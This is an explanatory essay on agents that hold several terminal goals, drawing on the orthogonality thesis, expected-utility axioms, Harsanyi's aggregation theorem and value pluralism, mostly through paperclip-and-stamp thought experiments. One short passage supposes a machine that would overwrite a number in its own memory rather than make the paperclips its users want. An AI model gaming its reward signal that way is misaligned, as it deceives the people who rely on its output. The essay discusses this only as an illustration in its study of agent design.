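# Several terminal goals in one agent: coexistence, conflict and the orthogonality thesis

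## What a terminal goal is, and two meanings of independence

A terminal goal, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake and not only as a means to something else. An agent is any person, animal or machine that chooses actions for the outcomes they lead to. In the best-known thought experiments about artificial intelligence, the agent has exactly one terminal goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. People seem to have several. A woman can want her children to be safe and also want to finish her novel, without wanting either only as a means to the other. A machine might have several terminal goals too.

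An agent like this raises questions that a single-minded one does not. Its goals may favour different actions, so something has to settle what it does. Another question is whether its goals must be independent of one another for its choices to be coherent, meaning that it chooses as if by one stable ranking of outcomes. A third is whether any collection of goals could belong to an agent of any ability. This last question extends a claim that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

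### Ends and means

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of someone who wants to buy chocolate. They have to drive to the supermarket and need keys to get into the car, so they put the keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and they take the keys out again. Having the keys was an instrumental goal, something they wanted because it helped with another goal, so they stopped wanting it when it no longer helped.

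The chocolate is different because someone who enjoys eating it does not derive that preference from beliefs about what eating it will lead to later, according to Arbital's online reference entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*. But a goal can be both terminal and instrumental. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Intrinsic values* gives the example of a person who wants to own a dog as a way of having a companion. If she would still want the dog even with all the company she could ask for, then the dog is also a terminal goal.

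Instrumental goals change with beliefs about the facts. Yudkowsky imagines wanting to give penicillin to a sister who has pneumonia. Anyone who came to believe that the drug would kill her would try just as hard to keep it from her, and their wish for her to live would not have changed.

He then sets the case out formally with a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. The sister living scores 1 and the sister dying scores 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The agent picks the action with the higher expected utility. Penicillin has no score of its own and matters only because it changes the probabilities. Yudkowsky concludes that instrumental value is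 a shortcut for planning, because when one state reliably leads to another that the agent wants, aiming at the first saves effort. A planner should drop the shortcut when the first state doesn't lead to the second.

An agent may visibly pursue far more things than it wants for their own sake. Yudkowsky mentions the mistake, in abstract discussion, of supposing that an agent that cares only about passing on its genes would starve unless somebody gave it a separate terminal goal of eating. It would eat, because starved agents pass on few genes.

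All of this describes an idealised decision-maker. Yudkowsky himself thinks that people cannot directly observe their own terminal values and have to work them out, which they can easily get wrong. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek warn in *Terminal Value*, a 2014 wiki entry, that the concept does not usefully apply to every AI, and that nobody knows how well it applies to living things. So the definition is clear, but whether a given person or machine has anything that fits it is still an open question.

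### Terminal does not mean supreme

The word "terminal" misleads people into thinking that a terminal value can't be outweighed. Yudkowsky first tried defining terminal values as desirable whatever else they lead to, but he saw the problem at once. If saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he writes, he would cry for a while and withhold the penicillin. Surely he would still value her life for its own sake. The formal version allows for this because the utility function scores whole outcomes. "The sister recovers and the Earth is gone" gets a single score, in which her survival can count in its favour while the loss of everything else counts far more against it.

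Not everyone accepts this use of the word. In June 2014, commenters argued about it on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, under the essay *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*. One commenter said they had a strong terminal goal of eating delicious barbecue. It influenced their long-term plans somewhat, since good food near the office was a small reason for keeping a job, but many other things could override it. Another commenter asked, "So who would you kill if they stood between you and a good barbecue?"

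The question raised a serious objection. The objector argued that "terminal" means final or maximal, as in "terminal illness", which doesn't just mean an illness somewhat worse than others. A goal that gives way to weightier ones is in the middle of the hierarchy and should have a different name. The objector could also point to the forum's stock example, Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Clippy is alarming partly because nobody can talk it out of doing this, and if terminal goals could give way, somebody could.

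The fullest reply is a story about a woman with only two terminal goals. She wants people not to suffer extreme anguish and, much less strongly, she wants to eat bacon. She learns from experience that poverty, loneliness and ill health lead to anguish, so she also comes to value money, friends and health as ways to prevent it. One day she has the chance to eat an extra slice of bacon, but taking it would somehow leave hundreds of strangers thousands of dollars poorer. She turns it down, so her instrumental goal of protecting other people's money outweighs her terminal goal of eating bacon.

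That is coherent, and it shows that the two sides were measuring different things. Goals can be ordered by importance or by explanation. To trace the order of explanation, someone keeps asking "and why do you want that?" until the only answer left is "I just do". The goal reached at that point is terminal, but it can have any level of importance, and the woman's love of bacon is a terminal goal that ranks low.

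Clippy is also stubborn because paperclips are its *only* goal, as the same commenter pointed out. Argument can change Clippy's beliefs, and so its instrumental goals, but Clippy would give up paperclips only if it cared about something else.

The reply is right about what "terminal" means. Its definition matches Yudkowsky's earlier usage and, as another participant noted, the way philosophers speak of things that have value in themselves. The objector was still describing a real possibility, because an agent might have a goal that no quantity of anything else could outweigh. But that would be a fact about how the agent ranks its goals, and it wouldn't affect whether the goal is terminal.

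### An agent that wants paperclips and stamps

Saying that one terminal goal outweighs another assumes that the agent has some way of comparing them. This report uses "combination rule" to mean whatever settles the choice when an agent's goals favour different options. The rule might give each goal a weight, put one goal strictly ahead of another, or demand a minimum of each. In a fairly realistic example from the LessWrong thread, a commenter who was asked who would build something like Clippy suggested that an actual company's AI might have the terminal values of obeying the laws of a certain country, raising the company's market value, and following its board's orders. The commenter added that the AI would also need "some way of handling precedence". Without that, the three values don't determine what the AI does when the board orders something illegal.

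Some machine-learning researchers build such rules deliberately. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system with a single numerical reward for its behaviour, while multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a separate reward for each objective. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes the basic procedure as combining the separate scores, perhaps after transforming them, and choosing an action based on the result. How to combine them is a main research topic in the field.

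Suppose a machine values both paperclips and stamps for their own sake, and each one it makes uses up one unit of the same limited material. The machine also wants the material, but only as a means, so it has two terminal goals, which together make up its goal set. The goal set leaves open the machine's combination rule, which determines how many stamps would make up for a lost paperclip. One version of the machine might treat the two goals as equals. Another might make stamps only when it could make no more paperclips, and for that version paperclips would be "terminal" in the objector's sense as well as the usual one.

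When material is scarce, the machine faces a goal conflict, meaning that no available option serves every goal as well as the agent could by pursuing that goal alone. Using all the material for paperclips would best serve the paperclip goal but leave no stamps. The conflict arises from the situation and can end without changing the machine's goals. If the goals were to have at least ten of each, a delivery with enough material for both would end it.

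Goals are inconsistent when no possible situation allows the agent to achieve them all. Suppose the machine wanted all of the material to become paperclips and some of it to become stamps. No amount of extra material would let it achieve both goals. People often confuse inconsistency with a conflict that arises only in some situations, and conclude from a single clash that the goals are inconsistent.

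Terminal goals can conflict in certain situations without contradicting each other, and each remains terminal, as a participant in the LessWrong argument pointed out. Such a conflict can be mistaken for a contradiction because terminal goals resemble axioms, in that an agent derives other goals from them and doesn't derive them from anything else. If two axioms contradict each other, the whole system built on them is ruined. The machine that runs short of material has a hard choice to make, but its goals still make sense.

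### Independent of what?

The objector also argued in the thread, "You can only have multiple terminal goals if they are all strictly orthogonal," and added that in general they would not be. "Orthogonal" literally means at right angles, and by extension it describes things that vary independently. The objector applied it to the relationship between an agent's goals, and apparently meant that they must never conflict.

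Independence means something else in Bostrom's thesis. "More or less any level of intelligence", he writes, "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal." He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point represents a possible artificial agent. Moving along one axis leaves the position on the other unchanged. "More or less" allows for some exceptions that he considers minor, such as a mind too simple to hold complicated goals. "In principle" means that he claims the combinations are logically possible, not that all of them would be easy to build.

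Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. "Capability" is a safer word, because "intelligence" can suggest wisdom or good sense, which he does not intend. An agent could be superb at achieving a goal that everyone else considers pointless. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

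The paperclip-and-stamp machine is a single point on this graph. Its position on the goal axis must represent both its goals and the rule for combining them, since a machine that values paperclips and stamps equally has different goals overall from one that always puts paperclips first. A more capable version would find more material and waste less of it. The graph doesn't show how the two goals affect each other, because it has no axis for that. Bostrom's examples of strange goals mostly involve one goal per agent, and he uses the singular, "any final *goal*". Extending the claim to sets of goals is natural, but it needs its own argument.

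Either kind of independence can also hold without the other. Suppose that the machine cared about stamps only when it had a paperclip to go with each one, like a collector of matching pairs. Its goals would then depend heavily on each other, because an extra stamp would have value only if there were a spare paperclip to match it. Yet we can imagine both a clumsy collector of this kind and a brilliant one, which is all that Bostrom's thesis requires. Now suppose that the thesis is false, and that every mind above a certain level of capability ends up caring about fairness, whatever it cared about before. Such a mind could still value paperclips and stamps separately.

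The question of whether goals are independent of each other also has more than one version. The objector wanted goals that never compete. Economists and decision theorists have closely studied a weaker requirement, that the value of getting more of one thing should not depend on how much the agent has of the other. The ordinary paperclip-and-stamp machine can meet this requirement while failing the objector's, because it may value each stamp the same however many paperclips it owns and still not have enough material for both.

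## How several goals become one ranking of outcomes

Suppose the paperclip-and-stamp machine values a paperclip twice as much as a stamp. We could then describe it as having a single goal, to maximise twice the number of paperclips plus the number of stamps. In online discussions of AI, people have used this example to argue that we can always combine two terminal goals into one, and that we can think of the machine as having either one goal or two.

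The argument is right about prediction. Six paperclips and five stamps score 17 on the combined function, while four paperclips and ten stamps score 18, so the machine prefers the second outcome. Anyone who knew both goals and the exchange rate between them would predict the same choice.

But the exchange rate was an assumption, because the two goals don't determine it. If a stamp were worth a fifth of a paperclip, the function would be five times the paperclips plus the stamps, and the machine would prefer the extra paperclips, by 35 to 30. So rewriting the goals as one function only describes a combination rule that the machine already has. It can't supply a rule to a machine that lacks one, and it gives no reason why the rule should add the numbers of paperclips and stamps rather than, say, multiply them.

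A single rule isn't always a utility function, either. Another example from these discussions is the rule "create a black hole if you can do so with a probability above 20%, and otherwise make as many stamps as possible". Suppose that getting nothing scores 0. An agent that follows this rule would prefer one certain stamp to a 19.9% chance of a black hole, so a black hole can score at most about five times as much as one stamp. It would also prefer a 20.1% chance of a black hole to a billion certain stamps, so a black hole must score at least about five times as much as a billion stamps. Together, these limits mean that a billion stamps can score at most about 1% more than one stamp, and this margin shrinks to zero as the two chances get closer to 20%. No utility function therefore fits an agent that follows this rule and always wants more stamps.

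### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which agents do have a utility function. Their theory is about prospects, which give chances to possible outcomes. An even chance of ten paperclips or nothing is a prospect, and so is the certainty of three stamps. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version of the theory with four axioms, which come to this for an agent's preferences:

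- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to having B for certain, and it prefers B to some other gamble between A and C. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles the matter.
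- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so after we mix the same chance of C into both.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how to build the utility function. If the machine's best possible outcome is ten paperclips and ten stamps, and its worst is nothing, we score these as 1 and 0. To score ten paperclips with no stamps, we look for a gamble between the best outcome and nothing that the machine would find exactly as good. If that gamble gives a two-thirds chance of the best outcome, the utility of ten paperclips with no stamps is two-thirds. Continuity is the main reason such a chance exists. Better outcomes get higher scores because the machine would need a higher chance of the best outcome to match them.

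The same method explains why the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of an outcome that scores two-thirds and one that scores one-third. Independence lets us replace each outcome with its matching gamble. The result is a one-half chance of the best outcome, because half of two-thirds plus half of one-third is one-half.

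Not everyone accepts the axioms. An agent that would never give up the slightest chance of a paperclip for any number of stamps violates continuity, and an agent that cannot rank some pairs of prospects violates completeness. Both cases come up again in later sections. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) acknowledges that independence is controversial too. He explains its appeal by saying that once an agent is on one branch of a gamble, what might have happened on the other branch is irrelevant.

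An agent that satisfies all four axioms might not maximise a weighted sum of its goals, such as "twice the paperclips plus the stamps". The axioms apply to its overall ranking of outcomes and don't specify how separate goals combine to produce it. For example, the collector who wants only matching pairs of paperclips and stamps could satisfy all four.

### Why the ranking becomes a weighted sum

The missing step comes from a theorem about societies. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) assumed that each person's preferences and society's ranking all satisfy the axioms. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two prospects, society is too. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

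Pitis, who works on machine learning, points out that the preferences combined this way might instead represent "a single individual's competing interests". For the machine, the paperclip ranking is how it would rank prospects if it wanted only paperclips, and the stamp ranking is how it would rank them if it wanted only stamps. Suppose that both rankings and the machine's overall ranking satisfy the axioms, and that the machine is indifferent overall whenever two prospects are level on both goals. Then

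overall utility = (paperclip weight × paperclip utility) + (stamp weight × stamp utility) + a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate their intuitive proof by dividing fruit between two people, but it works just as well for goals. In this example, none scores 0 and ten scores 1 on both the paperclip and stamp scales. Six paperclips score 0.6, and five stamps score 0.5. The task is to find the overall utility of having six paperclips and five stamps together.

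Suppose the machine is offered two bets on a fair coin. In the joint bet, it gets six paperclips and five stamps on heads, and nothing on tails. In the split bet, it gets six paperclips on heads and five stamps on tails. Both bets offer an even chance of six paperclips and an even chance of five stamps, so they are equally good judged by paperclips alone or by stamps alone. The machine must therefore be indifferent between them, and their expected utilities must be equal. The joint bet is worth half the utility of having both the paperclips and the stamps. The split bet is worth half the utility of the paperclips alone plus half the utility of the stamps alone. The utility of having both is therefore the sum of the utilities of having each alone.

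On the paperclip scale, six paperclips alone are as good as a 0.6 chance of ten paperclips. Neither option includes stamps, so the machine must again be indifferent between them overall. Six paperclips therefore have 0.6 times the overall utility of ten paperclips without stamps. We set the utility of those ten at two-thirds, so six paperclips contribute 0.4. If ten stamps without paperclips have an overall utility of one-third, five stamps contribute about 0.17. The total is about 0.57, which matches the original function's score of 17 out of a maximum of 30. The weights are two-thirds for paperclips and one-third for stamps.

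This proof assumes that any level of one goal can be combined with any level of the other, such as ten paperclips with no stamps. Harsanyi's 1955 proof relied on the same assumption without stating it, and according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk he made it explicit only in 1992. The combinations only have to be logically possible, so a shortage of material doesn't matter. Mathematicians have also proved the theorem without this assumption, but then more than one set of weights may be correct. For example, if paperclips and stamps always came in pairs, giving paperclips twice the weight of stamps would produce the same ranking as giving stamps twice the weight of paperclips.

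*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives a proof using linear algebra. The proof uses a table with a row of utilities for each individual and a column for each option. Suppose every individual's utility for option d equals their utility for a plus their utility for b minus their utility for c. Then every individual is indifferent between an even chance of a or b and an even chance of c or d. Whoever ranks the options for the group must be indifferent too, so the same formula gives the group's utility for d. The group's row must satisfy every formula of this kind that the individuals' rows all satisfy, and only weighted sums of those rows (plus a constant) do.

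Harsanyi's condition allows a goal to have a negative weight. A machine could be indifferent whenever two prospects are equally good on both goals and still prefer to have fewer stamps. A stronger condition rules this out. It requires the agent to prefer one prospect to another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. This seems obviously right for terminal goals, because an agent that preferred fewer stamps, other things being equal, wouldn't count as wanting stamps.

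### From persons to goals

One of the theorem's assumptions fits an agent's goals better than people. Pitis notes that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, and people often disagree about how likely things are. A single agent normally has one set of beliefs, which it can use for any of its goals.

Attitudes to risk are harder to carry over from people to goals. A person has her own preferences about gambles, but nothing in the bare goal of having paperclips determines whether six for certain are as good as a 0.6 chance of ten. An engineer who gives a machine a separate reward for each objective has answered this question. Nobody has answered it for a woman who wants her children to be safe and also wants to finish her novel. We could ask how she would gamble with the novel while her children's safety stayed the same, but her answers might depend on how safe they were.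 Then there would be no single scale for the novel to put into the sum.

The condition that connects the goals to the whole is also stronger than it looks. The collector of matching pairs would much rather have the joint bet than the split bet, since only the joint bet can bring any pairs, so the theorem's conclusion fails for that collector. The next section discusses when agents should care about such interactions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the condition holds approximately, the overall utility is still approximately a weighted sum.

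Another difficulty arises when an agent discounts its goals at different rates over time. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but play loses half its value with each day of delay, while work keeps 90%. Added up from today's point of view, playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever is worth 3.00, and playing today then working from tomorrow onwards is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today, planning to work tomorrow. But the next day the same calculation leads it to play again, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the three plans.

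Pitis proves that this problem is general. Under mild technical conditions, no way of combining goals with arbitrary discount rates satisfies the four axioms and Harsanyi's indifference condition and also keeps the agent's plans consistent over time. He recommends letting the reward for an action depend on what the agent has done before. For example, an agent that has already had its day of play could get no reward for another. Such an agent can stick to its plan, but it must remember how it has treated each goal so far.

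### Where the weights come from

The relative weights of two goals depend on the units used to measure them. Weights of two-thirds and one-third make paperclips look twice as important as stamps. If we count stamps in sheets of ten, the original function becomes twice the number of paperclips plus ten times the number of sheets. Stamps now seem to have the larger weight, although the machine makes the same choices as before.

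Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that choosing new endpoints for any utility scale multiplies all the old scores by a positive number and adds a constant, which leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. A claim that one goal has more weight than another therefore means nothing until we fix a scale for each goal. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix these scales. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), the theorem "leaves open how to choose the weights".

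If an agent avoids weights by counting how many of its goals favour each option, it ignores how much is at stake for each goal. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example in which a planner must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Four of them would get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under the other. The fifth has a fatal illness, and only the option with fewer toys would cure it. Four of the five children prefer the extra toy, but the planner should obviously save the fifth. An agent with five goals could face a choice with the same structure.

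One natural way to measure the stakes is to score each goal's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1, then add the scores with equal weights. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule for societies. The versions differ in whether "worst" and "best" refer to the options currently available or to all options possible in that setting.

Scoring each goal relative to the available options would make the paperclip-and-stamp machine behave oddly, because adding an option could change how it ranks the others. Suppose it can have either ten paperclips or ten stamps. Each option scores 1 on one goal and 0 on the other, so the machine is indifferent. If forty paperclips also become available, ten paperclips score only 0.25 on the paperclip goal. The machine now prefers ten stamps to ten paperclips, although neither option has changed.

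Peitler and Schlag argue that this kind of dependence on the menu can be reasonable. In an example they borrow from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had been a second one. The guest is plausibly being polite, since taking the last apple is ruder than taking one of two. But ten paperclips are the same outcome whatever else is on offer. A machine that changes how it ranks them whenever a new option is added doesn't have one stable ranking of outcomes, so it isn't coherent.

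Measuring by all possible options solves this problem but makes the weights depend on what is possible. If the machine could make up to a hundred paperclips but only ten stamps, each stamp would be worth ten paperclips. If a better printing press raised the limit to a hundred stamps, each stamp would be worth only one paperclip. But a better press seems to be no reason for the machine to care less about each stamp.

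Equal weights are hard to justify for goals in any case. Peitler and Schlag's derivation assumes that the planner ignores which person has which preferences, which is attractive because it treats people impartially. Goals have no claim to impartial treatment, so the woman who cares far more about preventing anguish than about eating bacon can give the first goal more weight without being unfair.

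Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agent already has an overall ranking of outcomes. In the example, we found the weight for paperclips from the machine's preferences, by finding the chance of getting ten of each that it would consider exactly as good as having ten paperclips and no stamps. So the theorem can't help an agent that wants two things and hasn't settled how to rank combinations of them.

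### Was there only ever one goal?

Some people think that using a common scale proves the agent had a single terminal goal all along. They argue that to weigh paperclips against stamps, the agent must measure both in terms of something they share. On this view, if it converts stamps into paperclips, it values stamps only for their worth in paperclips. If it converts both into some third thing, it values both only as means to that thing.

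This resembles a dispute in moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, monists believe there is only one ultimate value, while pluralists believe there are several, which don't reduce to one another or to a "supervalue". Philosophers in this debate usually ask what is valuable, not what some agent happens to want, but many of the arguments apply to both questions.

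A pluralist can reply that an exchange rate isn't another thing the agent wants. If the machine wanted paperclips only as a means to a high score, it would lose interest in them once it found an easier way to raise the score, just as the shopper lost interest in the car keys. But only paperclips and stamps can raise the score, because it is just twice the number of paperclips plus the number of stamps. Pitis makes the general point that an agent's preferences are basic and the numbers only represent them.

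A machine that wanted a certain part of its memory to contain a large number really would have a single goal. It might make paperclips for as long as doing so increased the number, but overwriting the number directly would satisfy its goal just as well. This machine and one that valued the paperclips themselves could behave identically for years, but the difference would still matter a great deal to anyone who relied on them for paperclips.

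The monist argument also assumes that settling a conflict requires a common measure. An animal might look for food when it is hungry, run when it is in danger, and freeze when it is both, without comparing food and safety on any scale. It would still settle the conflict, though its choices might not be coherent.

A theory of value needs what the pluralist philosopher Michael Stocker calls a function, which takes us from claims about what is good to claims about what we should do. Stocker (1996) warns that a clever theorist could turn any pluralist theory into a monist one by moving all the differences between values into the function. The formula "twice the paperclips plus the stamps" does the same with goals. Stocker adds that being able to compare two goods doesn't show that they are of one kind, and neither does putting them in one category, since everything belongs to the category of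 things.

The debate is confusing partly because philosophers mean several things when they call values "incommensurable". Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) explains that the word means lacking a common measure, but that there are many ways to lack one. Elsewhere Chang has argued that we can compare different values only in terms of a more comprehensive value that has them as parts. Suppose a philosophy department must choose between a very original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. The original candidate is better because she has more philosophical talent. Originality and a sense of history are parts of philosophical talent, not means to it. On this view, monists get the single standard of comparison they ask for, and pluralists can keep several values within it.

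### Regret over the lesser good

Pluralists have also argued from regret. One commentator in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service set out Stocker's reasoning. Suppose someone chooses the greater of two goods. If the lesser good was of the same kind, it was not better in any way, so they missed nothing and have nothing to regret. But people sometimes reasonably regret losing a lesser good that they were right to give up. So there must be more than one kind of good.

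Stocker limits the argument to regret over an option the person could have taken and rightly turned down. He agrees that someone with only one value could regret their own weakness of will, or having so little of some good to give.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka rejected the argument in "Monism and Rational Regret" (1996), which he then defended against several critics. He says regret requires the lesser good to be a separate instance of something good, but not a different *kind* of good. Suppose you can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another. You rightly choose the ten, but you can still regret that the other person got nothing, even if pleasure is the only good.

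Hooker (1996), who sides with Hurka, explains when it makes sense to regret a lesser good you gave up. If you give someone two pleasures instead of just one of them, there is nothing to regret, because the greater good includes the lesser. But the pleasure you give one person doesn't include the pleasure you could have given another, so you can reasonably regret the loss. Hurka says the same about pleasures at different times and pleasures that feel different, such as eating bagels and discussing philosophy. He thinks our feelings should be in proportion to the value of what we gain and lose, which leaves room for some regret over the smaller good.

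Stocker replied that if it matters who gets the pleasure, then there is more than one value, because each person matters separately. On his view, the mere fact that two goods are separate instances is not enough to justify regret. He couldn't reasonably regret having seen the film *Fargo* at one cinema when he could have had the same pleasure at another. Hurka answered that this begs the question. If any difference that can justify regret counts as a difference in kind, then regret requires different kinds of good only because Stocker has defined them that way. For Hurka, a theory is monistic if it gives "a single, uniform explanation of the goodness of all good things".

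Hurka seems right that regret alone doesn't prove pluralism. The cinema example shows that he needs to explain which differences between instances matter, but he can say that the two screenings would feel the same to the same person. Stocker seems right that we can't infer a single value just because someone can compare their options. Hurka is himself a moderate pluralist, who believes in a modest number of basic goods, so he isn't arguing that monism is true.

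Regret is even weaker evidence about machines, which might have no feelings about what they give up. Hurka's definition is more useful. A machine that wants only to maximise the total number of paperclips has one explanation for everything it values. It gives up nothing it wanted by making ten paperclips in one factory instead of five in another. The paperclip-and-stamp machine ultimately wants some things because of paperclips and others because of stamps, so it has two terminal goals even though one function describes its choices.

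### Aristotle's highest good

Scholars have had a similar argument about Aristotle, who held that the highest good for a human being is *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness". He also wrote that we choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. Scholars disagree about how there can be one highest end if we want these other things for their own sake.

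In 1965 W. F. R. Hardie distinguished two ways to understand Aristotle's highest good. It might be a dominant end, a single activity that ranks above all others, or an inclusive end, a life that contains several ends in some orderly arrangement. Hardie thought that Aristotle mostly meant a dominant end, philosophical contemplation. J. L. Ackrill argued for the inclusive reading in a 1974 lecture. Playing golf is part of a good holiday rather than a means to it, as buying a plane ticket is, so a person can play golf both for its own sake and for the sake of having a good holiday.

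Aristotle says that happiness lacks nothing, which fits Ackrill's view that a happy life contains every good worth having for itself. But near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes contemplation as the most perfect happiness, which fits Hardie's reading better. If Ackrill is right, having one overall end doesn't turn an agent's other ends into mere means.

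## Whether the goals must be independent of one another

An agent's choices can be coherent even if its goals depend on one another. The goals have to be independent only if we want to write the agent's utility function as a sum with one term for each goal. The collector of matching pairs, for example, can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but we can't describe its choices by adding a score for paperclips to a score for stamps.

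So the LessWrong commenter who said that several terminal goals must be "strictly orthogonal" was wrong, at least about coherence. The claim sounds more plausible than it is because people use "independent" to mean several different relations between goals.

### Independence in preference, in fact and in content

Two goals are *preferentially* independent if the agent's ranking of the possible outcomes for each goal does not depend on the outcome for the other. The ordinary paperclip-and-stamp machine prefers ten paperclips to nine whether it has no stamps or a thousand. The goals of a machine that wanted its paperclips to match the colour of its stamps would not be independent in this sense, because it would prefer red paperclips to blue ones if its stamps were red, and blue to red if they were blue.

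*Causal* and *statistical* independence depend on how the world works. Goals are causally independent if success on one doesn't affect the chance of success on the other. The goals of a machine that has to make both products from the same scarce material aren't causally independent, which is why they conflict. Goals are statistically independent if learning that one has succeeded doesn't change how likely it is that the other has.

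Suppose a load of paperclips and a load of stamps each have an even chance of arriving. The chance that both arrive is a half if they share a van, because they then arrive or get lost together, but only a quarter if they travel in two vans on unconnected routes. The collector therefore prefers the single van. A machine whose utility is twice the number of paperclips plus the number of stamps is indifferent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the two arrivals are linked. So an agent's utility function can be a simple sum even when its goals are neither causally nor statistically independent.

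*Definitional* independence means the goals don't overlap in content. The goals of having paperclips and having office supplies do overlap, since every paperclip is an office supply. The same paperclip counts towards both goals, so making it doesn't cause a separate success on the second.

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham warns against confusing the first two ideas. In *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (2013), he quotes a textbook which says that independence plays a similar role in utility theory and probability theory. He calls the analogy misleading because the usual notion of independence for utilities has very different properties from probabilistic independence.

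### What each condition allows

Multi-attribute utility theory deals with outcomes that vary in several respects. Decision analysts use it to help people with choices such as where to build an airport. An attribute is a scale that shows how far someone has achieved an objective, so we can treat success on each terminal goal as an attribute. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) is the manuscript of a textbook on the theory, published in 1976. Later authors take their definitions of independence from the textbook.

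Preferential independence, the weakest of its main conditions, concerns only outcomes that are certain. It lets us score each goal separately and ensures that overall utility rises with each score, but it doesn't determine how the scores combine. Even so, *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes it as quite a strong condition that people's preferences don't always meet.

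Ralph Keeney introduced a stronger condition, utility independence, in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971). Paperclips are utility independent of stamps if the agent's ranking of *gambles* over paperclips doesn't depend on how many stamps it has. A certain outcome is a gamble with one possible result, so utility independence implies preferential independence, as Keeney points out in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (1976). The reverse doesn't hold. A machine with no stamps might choose four paperclips for sure over an even chance of ten or none, but take the gamble once it had plenty of stamps. It would always prefer more paperclips to fewer, but its attitude to risk would depend on its stamps. The same is true of the woman whose willingness to gamble with her novel depends on her children's safety.

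If paperclips are utility independent of stamps, a change in the number of stamps can only stretch the paperclip scale or shift it up or down. If stamps are also utility independent of paperclips, the utility function must have the form

utility = *ax* + *by* + *cxy*

where *x* is the score for paperclips, *y* is the score for stamps, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. For any fixed *y*, utility is a straight-line function of *x*, and the same is true the other way round. One number, *c*, therefore captures the whole interaction between the goals. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, explain that a positive interaction makes the two goods complements, which are worth more together, while a negative one makes them substitutes.

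More goals can mean many more interactions. If we know only that each individual goal is utility independent of the rest, every group of two or more goals may need its own interaction constant, and ten goals have 1,013 such groups. If every group of goals is also utility independent of the rest, one constant is enough for all the interactions.

Analysts have found preferences like these in practice. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes questioning the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She had to balance the risk of running short against the risk of blood going out of date. He confirmed that utility independence held and built a function that seemed to represent her preferences fairly well. He also describes a study by Yntema and Klem in which twenty US Air Force pilots judged how safe it was to land with different cloud heights,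 visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers used a function that allowed for interactions between these factors, compared its predictions with the pilots' choices between forty pairs of situations, and found the results satisfactory. These attributes are instrumental, since pilots want high cloud only so that they can land safely, but an analyst could ask someone the same kinds of questions about their terminal goals.

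*Additive* independence is the strongest condition. Under the textbook's definition, which Shoham gives, preferences over gambles depend only on the chances for each attribute taken separately, not on how successes on different attributes coincide. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, state that attributes are additively independent if and only if we can write the utility function as a sum with one term for each attribute.

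### A coherent agent whose goals interact

Suppose we score each of two goals from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. An agent has the utility function

*u* = 0.4*x* + 0.4*y* + 0.2*xy*.

Complete success on both goals is worth 1, complete success on only one is worth 0.4, and failure on both is worth 0. The agent can choose between two bets on a fair coin:

- In the joint bet, it succeeds on both goals or on neither. The expected utility is half of 1 plus half of 0, which is 0.5.
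- In the split bet, it succeeds on only the first goal or on only the second. The expected utility is half of 0.4 plus half of 0.4, which is 0.4.

Each goal has an even chance of success in both bets, but the agent prefers the joint bet, so its goals are not additively independent. The agent is still coherent because it always prefers the bet with the higher expected utility.

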